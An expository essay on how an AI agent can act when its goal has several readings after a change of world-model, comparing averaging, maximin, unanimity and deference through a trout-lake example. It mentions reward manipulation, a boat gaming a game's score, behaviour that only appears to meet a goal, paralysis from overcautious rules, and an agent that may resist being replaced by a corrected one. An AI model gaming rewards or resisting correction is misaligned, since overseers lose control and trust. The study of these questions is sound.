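# The costs of cautious rules for acting on an ambiguous goal: paralysis, status-quo bias and lost value

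## One goal, several readings: the problem and an example

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. It needs a model of the world, which lists the states the world can be in and predicts how each action changes them. It also needs a way to rank those states. Decision theorists usually write the ranking as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers for better ones. The function is defined only for the states in the model it was written for. If a designer writes it for a model made of atoms, and the agent later adopts a better model that contains no atoms, the agent has to translate the function into the new model before it can plan.

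Often more than one translation of a goal is defensible. Researchers have proposed cautious rules for these cases, such as planning for the worst translation, acting only where all translations agree, or asking a person. Each rule guards against acting confidently on a wrong translation, but each also has a drawback. The agent may do nothing, rely on a default that nobody chose with care, or pass up a large benefit to avoid a small risk.

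### How a goal loses its meaning

The standard treatment of the problem is De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. A quantum model doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects and may not include them at all.

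A designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Forbidding the agent to change its model doesn't solve the problem either. The tutorial *Ontology identification* illustrates this with an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the simulation.

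So the agent must translate. De Blanc's method starts with an old model, O₀, a utility function U over its states, and a new model, O₁. He looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from new states to old ones, because it is the new states that lack values and the old function that can supply them. The map is probabilistic: it sends each new state s to a probability distribution over old states o. The translated utility is then the probability-weighted mean of the old utilities:

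U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc ignores the names of the states and compares only how the two models behave. He pairs φ with a second map that runs from old states to new ones. With both maps, one can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. If the maps are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction and for the sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

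In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new cells and improved them by small changes, reaching several different solutions depending on where it started. The best of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, which is what most people would expect.

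The result is tidy partly because the goal is at the end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the same map would have given the new middle cell a value of about one half, though the designer never considered that cell. Even for the original goal, de Blanc mentions a second answer, which he considers a stretch. Since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, it might stand one step short of the right end. The designer had no reason to choose between "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" because they are the same cell in a four-cell corridor, but they are different cells in a five-cell one.

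### Why predictions do not settle the translation

Physics has a real example. Newtonian physics had one quantity called mass, but relativity has two: proper mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which increases with speed. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the Newtonian word partially referred to both and did not definitely refer to either, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998). An engineer told in 1850 to keep a body's mass constant would have seen only one meaning in the instruction, but it now has two, which conflict once the body moves fast enough.

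Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about what both can observe but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent can be sure of expressing its hidden variable in terms of the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if its own variable meets two conditions. The observations must be independent of one another once the variable is known, and each observation alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, since distant parts of the gas have nothing in common beyond their temperature and any one part reveals it. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore have less trouble translating its goal into a new model than it first seems.

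Wentworth and Lorell also point out that concepts tend to converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks often end up with similar internal structure. This is good reason to think that many goals will survive a change of model. But the guarantee applies only to models that agree in their predictions, and an agent usually drops a model because its predictions failed.

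Two models can produce nearly identical outputs from entirely different internal representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. If two such models give exactly the same output probabilities then, under a mild condition, their representations match up to a linear transformation. But Nielsen and colleagues also built pairs of models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc also uses, shrinks towards zero while their representations get no closer. They found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on ordinary images. De Blanc compares small state machines rather than neural networks, so this result is a reason for caution about his criterion but doesn't refute it.

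A good fit can even be uninformative if the map is flexible enough. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks try to map a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm that people can follow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map can take any form. Their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on a grammatical task even for language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but that restriction is the researcher's own assumption about how networks store information. Likewise, when translating a goal, the designer has to supply any preference for simple maps, or for maps that keep the ends of a corridor at the ends.

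Human feedback narrows the possible readings of a goal but doesn't always leave just one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval fits both the goal of grasping the ball and the goal of appearing to grasp it. Lang and Forré show that even someone who knows exactly how the evaluators form their beliefs can be left with some ambiguity about the goal. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluators' beliefs, taken over everything they observe, cover all the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. This condition is demanding, but feedback can in principle meet it.

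Sometimes no further fact would settle what an ambiguous goal means. The diamond-making agent counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. After it learns about nuclei, it finds that most carbon has six neutrons and that some, carbon-14, has eight. The agent can know everything about neutrons and still have no answer to whether a diamond of carbon-14 counts, because its old utility function does not specify whether the number of neutrons matters. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. Everyone may agree about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters.

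### The trout in the lake

A *reading* is a candidate translation of the goal, written as a utility function over the new model. The agent's *credence* in a reading is the probability it assigns to that reading being correct. An invented example shows how the rules differ.

An agent manages a mountain lake, with instructions to keep as many trout in it as possible. In its first model a fish either is a trout or is not. Genetic tests then lead it to a better model, in which the lake holds a native strain that lives nowhere else, the descendants of hatchery fish that someone released decades ago, and crosses between the two. Some trout hatch in the lake and others swim in from outside. The word "trout" now has three readings:

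- **Reading A:** every fish that the agent used to count as a trout still counts.
- **Reading B:** only trout that hatched in the lake count.
- **Reading C:** only trout of the native strain count.

The agent has old letters and stocking records from the people who set the goal. Those people wrote mostly about total numbers, often about a lake that could sustain itself, and seldom about the native strain, so the agent gives these three readings credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

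It has three options. It can wait, which leaves the lake as it is. It can take a small step and clean one gravel bed where trout spawn. Or it can take a large step and open a gate to the river, which would bring in many new fish and crowd out the native ones. Each point in the table stands for a hundred more fish of the kind that counts.

| Action | A (0.5) | B (0.4) | C (0.1) | Worst score | Average |
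|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small step | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Large step | 10 | 8 | −4 | −4 | 7.8 |

*Averaging*, the usual standard of comparison, picks the action with the highest credence-weighted mean score. For the large step, this mean is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 7.8, so the agent opens the gate.

*Maximin* picks the action whose worst score over all readings is highest. The worst scores are 0, 1 and −4, so the agent cleans the gravel bed.

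The *agreement rule* needs a *default action*, which the agent takes when no other action is approved. Here the default is to wait. The agent departs from it only for an action that scores at least as high as waiting under every reading. The large step fails because it scores lower than waiting under C. The small step passes, so the agent again cleans the gravel bed.

Under *deference*, the agent consults a person, or hands them the choice, when the readings conflict. They conflict here because the large step is best under A and B but worst under C. The agent therefore writes to the fisheries office, and what happens next depends on the reply.

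### Measuring what caution loses

*Lost value* is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one available. Value can be measured by the average over readings or by the true reading, and the amount lost depends on which measure is used.

| Action | Lost if A is true | Lost if B is true | Lost if C is true | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | 1 | 7.8 |
| Small step | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5.9 |
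| Large step | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On average, an agent that follows maximin or the agreement rule gives up 5.9 points, about three quarters of what was available. If A is true, it gives up 8 points, or eight hundred trout. If C is true, it gives up nothing, and its caution saves 5 points because it gains a hundred native trout instead of losing four hundred.

Neither yardstick is neutral. No rule can beat averaging by the first, because averaging maximises the quantity it measures, and that measure is only as good as the credences that go into it. The second needs no credences, but the agent cannot apply it when choosing, because it does not know which reading is true. Weighting the losses under A, B and C by the credences connects the two. The small step's weighted losses total 6.4 and the large step's total 0.5, a difference of 5.9, the same as by the first yardstick. If A and B keep their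 relative credences, the agent's credence in C would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.59 before the small step had the better average.

### Doubt about the goal and doubt about the facts

The agent at the lake could also be sure what "trout" means but not know what will happen when it opens the gate, for example because the river may carry a fish disease. This is factual uncertainty. The table could describe it with the same numbers and sums if A, B and C stood for three states of the river.

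The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* similarly distinguishes uncertainty about basic moral principles from uncertainty about morally relevant facts. Its standard example of factual uncertainty comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient with a skin complaint one of three drugs. One will mostly relieve the complaint, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell the last two apart. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, the safe drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others 0. Averaging recommends the safe drug, so it is not a reckless rule. In the lake example, it would also switch to the small step if the large step's score under C fell below −63.

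The two kinds of doubt differ in how an agent can resolve them. If the agent opens the gate and counts the fish, it learns whether the river carried disease, but it can't learn from any count whether hatchery fish were supposed to matter.

Factual doubt also differs from doubt about the goal in that it involves a single utility function for scoring every outcome, whereas each reading of a goal has its own. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, one can stretch or shift it, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it still represents the same preferences. The lake table makes scores comparable across readings by assuming that a fish that counts under C is worth exactly as much as a fish that counts under A. Someone who cares about the native strain might well object to that assumption.

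Some recent agent designs separate uncertainty about the user's goal from other uncertainty. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much its next action would vary across plausible interpretations of the goal, and how unsure it would remain once the interpretation was fixed. If the first figure is high, it asks the user, and if the second is high, it checks the world. It asks first because what needs checking can depend on what the user meant. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model rates from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and must ask for clarification once the rating reaches a threshold. Both systems suit a user who has a preference but didn't state it, whereas the people who wrote the lake agent's goal may never have thought about strains of trout, and so may have no preference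 to state.

The boundary is not always clear. De Blanc suggests at the end of his paper that a designer might give the agent one large model, assign utilities to only some of its states and let the agent extend them to the rest. The agent's model would then never change, but the agent would still have to decide what the goal means in states to which the designer assigned no utility.

The distinction matters for judging the evidence on caution, because much of it comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect a reward. There, the reward usually defines success, and the uncertainty is about what actions will lead to. Experiments can therefore measure how much reward a cautious program loses by avoiding dangers that turn out not to exist, whereas the agent at the lake has no such score to measure the loss against.

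## Choosing for the worst reading

Maximin leads the agent at the lake to clean the gravel bed, which guarantees a gain of at least a hundred fish of the kind that counts, whichever of the three readings is right. If the agent used averaging instead, it would open the gate, and by its own credences there would be a one-in-ten chance that the lake loses four hundred.

Maximin's choice does not depend on those credences. Another careful reader of the same old letters might have given reading C enough weight for averaging to choose the gravel bed too, but maximin would choose it either way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that the real world is too complicated for any agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, and that averaging over hypotheses that are all wrong can make an agent confidently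 mistaken. They prefer a lower bound on what the agent will achieve to a prediction of its average performance. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a version of the maximin rule from axioms about preferences in 1989.

The case for maximin gets stronger as agents become more capable. An agent that compares a million actions is more likely than one that compares ten to come across an action with a badly inflated score, and it will tend to pick that action because it looks for the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled in one place to collect points instead of winning the race. Under maximin, an inflated score in one reading does no harm if another reading scores the same action correctly. Under averaging,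 the correct reading has to outweigh the others, which is hard for a reading with as little credence as C. But maximin only gives this protection if the correct reading is in the set. Without C, the worst score for opening the gate is 8, and a maximin agent opens it.

### Setting the status quo to zero

Maximin compares scores across readings, so its choice can depend on where each reading's zero is set. In the lake table, waiting scores 0 under every reading. Suppose the designer sets the zero at opening the gate instead, by subtracting each reading's score for the gate from all of that reading's scores. The gate now scores 0 under every reading, cleaning the gravel bed scores −8, −6 and 5, and waiting scores −10, −8 and 4. Each reading still ranks the three actions as before, but maximin now selects opening the gate. Averaging's choice doesn't change, because every action's average falls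 by 7.8.

One design for a low-impact agent therefore fixes the zero point in advance, so that whatever would happen if the agent shut down at once scores 0 on every reading. Shutting down then has a worst score of 0, so maximin never picks an action that is expected to be worse than shutdown on even one reading. This guarantee doesn't depend on the units of each reading, since multiplying a score by ten does not change its sign. The units do affect which of the remaining actions the agent picks. Because maximin raises the lowest score, the agent can end up spending most of its effort on a reading that is hard to satisfy or is scored in small units.

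A maximin agent can still learn about its goal. Suppose the goal has two possible readings and the agent can choose among three outcomes. The first outcome scores 5 under the first reading and 0 under the second, the second outcome does the reverse, and the third is a compromise that scores 3 under both. With no further information, the agent chooses the compromise. Now suppose it will first see a signal that indicates the right reading 75 per cent of the time, whichever reading that is. A plan to follow the signal has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 under either reading, so the agent prefers the plan to the compromise. It needs to know that the signal is more than 60 per cent reliable, but it needs no prior credences in the readings. It also has to commit to the plan before seeing the signal, because if it applied maximin again afterwards, with both readings still possible,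 it would go back to the compromise.

The lake is a less favourable case. Suppose the agent could look up a letter that shows, with 99 per cent reliability, whether the native strain was what mattered. It could plan to open the gate if the letter points away from C and clean the gravel bed otherwise. This plan has an expected score of 9.92 under A and 7.94 under B. Under C it scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95, which is less than the 1 that the agent gets by always cleaning the gravel bed, so maximin rules the plan out. An agent that averages over the readings would use the letter, since it raises the mean score from 7.8 to about 8.2. In the earlier case, the signal could raise the score under both readings. Here the letter can't raise the score under C, because maximin already takes the best action under that reading. The agent could therefore use the letter without lowering its worst-case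 score only if the letter were infallible.

The promise about shutdown has other limits. It concerns expected scores given what the agent knows, so an action can pass the test and still look harmful to people who know more. The designers could tell the agent everything they know, but if that includes what a later signal would reveal about the goal, the agent gains nothing from the signal. The agent must also predict what would happen after a shutdown, including whether people would go on to build a better AI. If the set contains two exactly opposed readings, the agent can only shut down, a form of the paralysis that the agreement rule also produces. A reading outside the set has no protection. If people later notice that the right reading is missing and want to build a corrected agent, the first agent may have reason to stop them.

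### Inferring the goal from a flawed reward

In the lake example, the readings came from old documents, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a designer's reward function, which may be wrong. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that Rob might meet lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary score.

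Rob treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants and not as the definition of it. It assumes that she was likely to write a function that works well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k · G)

Here G is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in the training environment, and k stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate true reward. The training environment contained no lava, so candidates that differ only in how they score lava fit Alice's function equally well, and Rob has no evidence about whether lava is harmless or disastrous.

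Rob draws a sample of these candidates and chooses the path whose worst score over the sample is highest. Maximising the average instead would amount to planning with a single reward function, their mean, and the doubt about lava would no longer affect the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried using one worst candidate for the whole path and using a separate one at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it proved much more robust. It needs only one candidate in the sample that penalises lava, whereas the whole-path version needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

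They also had to choose a reference point to count as zero. Setting it at Rob's starting position makes Rob stay put when very unsure. Setting it at the average mix of terrain from training makes Rob look for a path like those already known, and this gave the best results of the three reference points they compared.

The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the easier tests, Rob had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which identified lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that Rob touched lava in a substantially smaller share of runs when it planned for the worst case than when it followed Alice's function literally. Both methods did worse when Alice's function relied on a classifier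 that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, and so could label lava as the target.

These results come from small grid worlds and are not backed by a theorem. Every candidate reward was a weighted sum of terrain features. If no such sum comes close to what Alice wants, the worst case over the sample is a poor guide to the worst case for her. Rob also avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Rob would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

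### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove theorems about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent has a countable collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes models in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest.

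The choice of threshold can change what the agent does. If the lake agent applied the same cut-off with β at 0.95, it would include all three readings and clean the gravel bed. With β at 0.85, readings A and B would be enough, so it would drop C and open the gate.

A pessimistic agent like this has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a person or trusted program that can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under those models. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

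Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and that the chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of one particular imaginary model. This model matches the true world exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation made before the event can separate the two, so the imaginary model stays about as credible as it was relative to the true one. While it is in the set, any policy that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or calls the mentor. Nobody has to specify in advance which events would be bad.

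The bound can require a β very close to 1 because w may be tiny. If w is one in a million, 99 per cent assurance requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter respond that the agent could begin with a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions. That would raise the probability of both the true model and its imaginary twin.

Both results assume that the agent's world-models include the true world. The performance result also assumes that the agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and the safety theorem covers only events that a program can detect within set limits of time and memory. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent's actual rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount, and they reserve zero for the imagined disaster. If actual rewards could also fall to zero, the agent's worst-case value might keep returning to zero, and the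 agent might never stop calling the mentor.

For any given β, the theorem gives a guarantee only about events whose w is larger than 1 − β. It could hardly cover more, since almost everything an agent does is unprecedented under some description. The theorem also applies to harmful and beneficial events alike, so it would cover the first opening of the lake's gate even if everybody would have welcomed the new fish.

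The theorem also does not make the agent behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. An observer testing the coin for bias will eventually become 99 per cent sure that it is biased, which would probably never have happened with the mentor alone. The theorem allows this because it covers only the agent's own final step towards an event. The agent can bring the observer close to 99 per cent and then leave the mentor to make the toss that reaches it.

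### Sets of probabilities

It is a strong assumption that one world-model is exactly true, since a real environment contains people and programs at least as complicated as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework, to avoid this assumption, as Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). In this framework, a hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions over the outcomes of an action instead of a single one, and the agent values the action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore be precise about some things and vague about others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the behaviour of the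 people around it.

The agent doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true and has to learn from experience. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by *regret*, the shortfall in its total reward over T rounds:

regret = T · V − expected total reward

V is the highest worst-case value any action has under the true hypothesis. Low regret means the agent does nearly as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start and planned for the worst case within it. The best action in hindsight might have produced much more value. Appel and Kosoy chose this weaker benchmark partly because, in some environments, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. When the people around the robot turn out to be helpful, the guarantee improves only if the robot also has a narrower hypothesis that describes their helpfulness.

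Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret for a wide range of problems, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a different algorithm for a class of problems in which the reward and the constraints on outcomes are linear. It runs in polynomial time, the usual standard of efficiency, and keeps total regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible. Average regret per round therefore falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. Small changes to the problem, such as giving the set of possible outcomes flat sides instead of a round boundary, make it NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves all large cases quickly. In several of these variants, finding the best worst-case action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

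In both works the agent knows its reward function, so it can calculate the reward once it sees an outcome. The lake agent can't do that without knowing which reading is right, so it can use the worst-case rule, but the guarantees about learning don't apply to it. Cohen and Hutter's performance result doesn't apply either, because their agent observes its rewards.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the approach to a much wider class of utility functions. It concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs a vast range of computable hypotheses about its environment. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. A designer can treat the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, and must then decide how good or bad death is. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating it as ignorance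 about what comes next is just as natural, and this leads to a set of probability distributions. The designer still supplies a single utility function in both cases.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on simple gambling problems. In one, the first of two levers pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first has been paying more. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could be using the first lever as bait. If there is no adversary, the agent may keep missing out on an average of up to 0.3 per pull.

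In another test, one lever pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying lever also carries a chance of losing 1,000 points. The averaging agent needs a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent does without one and plans for the worse case. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

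| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Averaging | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Averaging | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Averaging | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, planning for the worst did no better than averaging with an accurate prior. It outperformed only an agent that put the risk at 1 per cent when it was 99 per cent. When most worlds were safe, it avoided the rare catastrophes, but its median regret was about a hundred times that of the averaging agent, equivalent to pulling the poorer lever 99 times.

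## Acting only where all readings agree, and how one veto stops action

Unlike maximin, the agreement rule doesn't need a common scale for the readings. It compares two actions separately under readings A, B and C, and allows a change only if the new action is no worse under any of them.

### Ranking by unanimity

If U₁ to Uₙ are the readings, the rule ranks action a above action b when

Uᵢ(a) ≥ Uᵢ(b) for every reading i, and Uᵢ(a) > Uᵢ(b) for at least one.

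At the lake, cleaning the gravel bed ranks above waiting because it scores 2, 2 and 1 under readings A, B and C, while waiting scores 0 under all three. The agent can't rank opening the gate against either of these actions, because opening the gate does better than both under A and B but worse than both under C. The agent can therefore rank only one of the three pairs of actions, and decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*.

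An unranked pair differs from a tie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, a small improvement to one side breaks a tie but can leave an unranked pair unranked. Suppose the agent could fit the gate with a screen that saves a hundred native trout. The gate's scores would rise to 11, 9 and −3, but the agent still couldn't rank it against waiting.

Standard expected utility theory requires complete preferences. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that this assumption is too strong to describe how people behave, as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, drops the assumption for rankings of lotteries over a countable set of outcomes. He shows that such a ranking amounts to unanimity among some set of utility functions exactly when it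 is transitive, ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, and satisfies continuity and independence conditions. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.

An incomplete ranking leaves open what the agent should do when it must choose between two options it hasn't ranked against each other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield write in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory offers no advice here because it treats such an agent as irrational. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, fills the gap with an *inertia assumption*, under which a person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it.

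Bewley's theory concerns doubt about facts. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) describes it using one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The person gives up the status quo only for an act with higher expected utility under every distribution. The agreement rule replaces distributions with readings, treats ties more leniently, and takes the default action as the status quo. What the agent does depends heavily on the default. If the gate already stood open and the default were to leave it open, the agent would leave it open, because both of the other actions score lower under A and B.

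### No trades between readings

Averaging favors opening the gate because the gains under A and B outweigh the loss of four hundred native trout under C. The agreement rule never accepts a loss under one reading in return for gains under others. It allows cleaning the gravel bed because someone who believed any one of the three readings would have no reason to prefer waiting. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice "objectively rational" if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively rational" if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. In their model, unanimity describes the objective kind and maximin the subjective kind.

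The agreement rule also avoids numbers that people could dispute. It uses only the order of the actions under each reading, and stretching or shifting all the scores under a reading doesn't change that order. It doesn't need credences either. If an action scores at least as high as waiting under every reading, its average is at least as high whatever the credences are. If it scores lower under even one reading, enough credence in that reading would give it a lower average. The rule therefore approves exactly those actions that averaging would rank at least as high as waiting for every possible set of credences.

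When waiting scores 0 under every reading, maximin always picks an action that the agreement rule approves. The two rules differ only when several actions pass, since maximin then compares their worst scores and the agreement rule may not rank them. Gilboa and colleagues prove a related result for doubt about probabilities. If a person chooses an option with a certain outcome whenever unanimity doesn't favour the uncertain one, and their choices also meet a few ordinary axioms, then maximin describes all their choices. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of caution.

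Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a softer form of the same asymmetry. A very powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, but only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly. He writes that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence," so preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

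He doesn't give each person a veto, so a single faint objection would not stop the AI from acting, but the strong and settled wishes of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

### One opposed reading

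Under strict unanimity, weak objections count as much as strong ones. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes a group of experts who must all agree before one policy replaces another, so each has a veto.

Suppose the lake agent finds a water-damaged note among the old letters. It could conceivably mean that the founders thought of trout as pests and wanted as few as possible. The agent now has a fourth reading:

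- **Reading D:** every fish that counts under A counts against the goal.

D is the exact opposite of A. The agent gives it a credence of 0.001 and scales the other credences down to make room.

| Action | A (0.4995) | B (0.3996) | C (0.0999) | D (0.001) | Worst score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small step | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1.90 |
| Large step | 10 | 8 | −4 | −10 | −10 | 7.78 |

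The small step now scores lower than waiting under D, so the agreement rule rejects it. Maximin also selects waiting, because every other action has a negative worst score. This is *paralysis*: every action except the default is vetoed by at least one reading. Averaging still favors the large step, whose average falls only from 7.8 to 7.78. D's credence would have to exceed about 0.42 before averaging switched even to the small step.

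The two cautious rules now lose an average of 7.78 points, up from 5.9, which is all that was available. A credence of one in a billion would have the same effect, because neither rule uses credences. The low-impact design that sets shutdown to zero shares this weakness.

With both A and D in the set, the agent may act only if it leaves the total number of trout exactly what it would have been otherwise. It could still replace hatchery trout with native ones, one for one, if both kinds hatched in the lake, because that scores 0 under A, B and D and more than 0 under C. But most useful work on a lake changes the number of fish at least slightly. The designer could exclude D, but would then need a principle for deciding which readings to include.

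### How quickly agreement runs out

Paralysis can also occur when no two readings are exact opposites. Suppose a proposed action has a 0.9 probability of being acceptable under each reading, independently of the others. The probability that it is acceptable under all n readings is 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of readings | Chance that all pass the action |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

For an action to have an even chance of passing all 50 readings, it would need a probability of about 0.986 of passing each one. Echenique and colleagues illustrate the same tendency with a stricter rule, under which a person gives up the status quo only if the new act's worst expected utility exceeds the status quo's best. This rule leaves more pairs of acts unranked as the set of probability distributions grows.

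Assuming independence probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because readings of the same goal tend to resemble one another. If the 50 readings fell into five families whose members always agreed, the chance of passing would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A, B and C overlap, since a native trout that hatched in the lake counts under all three. Opposed readings make passing less likely. D is the opposite of A, so no action that improves the score under one can pass the other.

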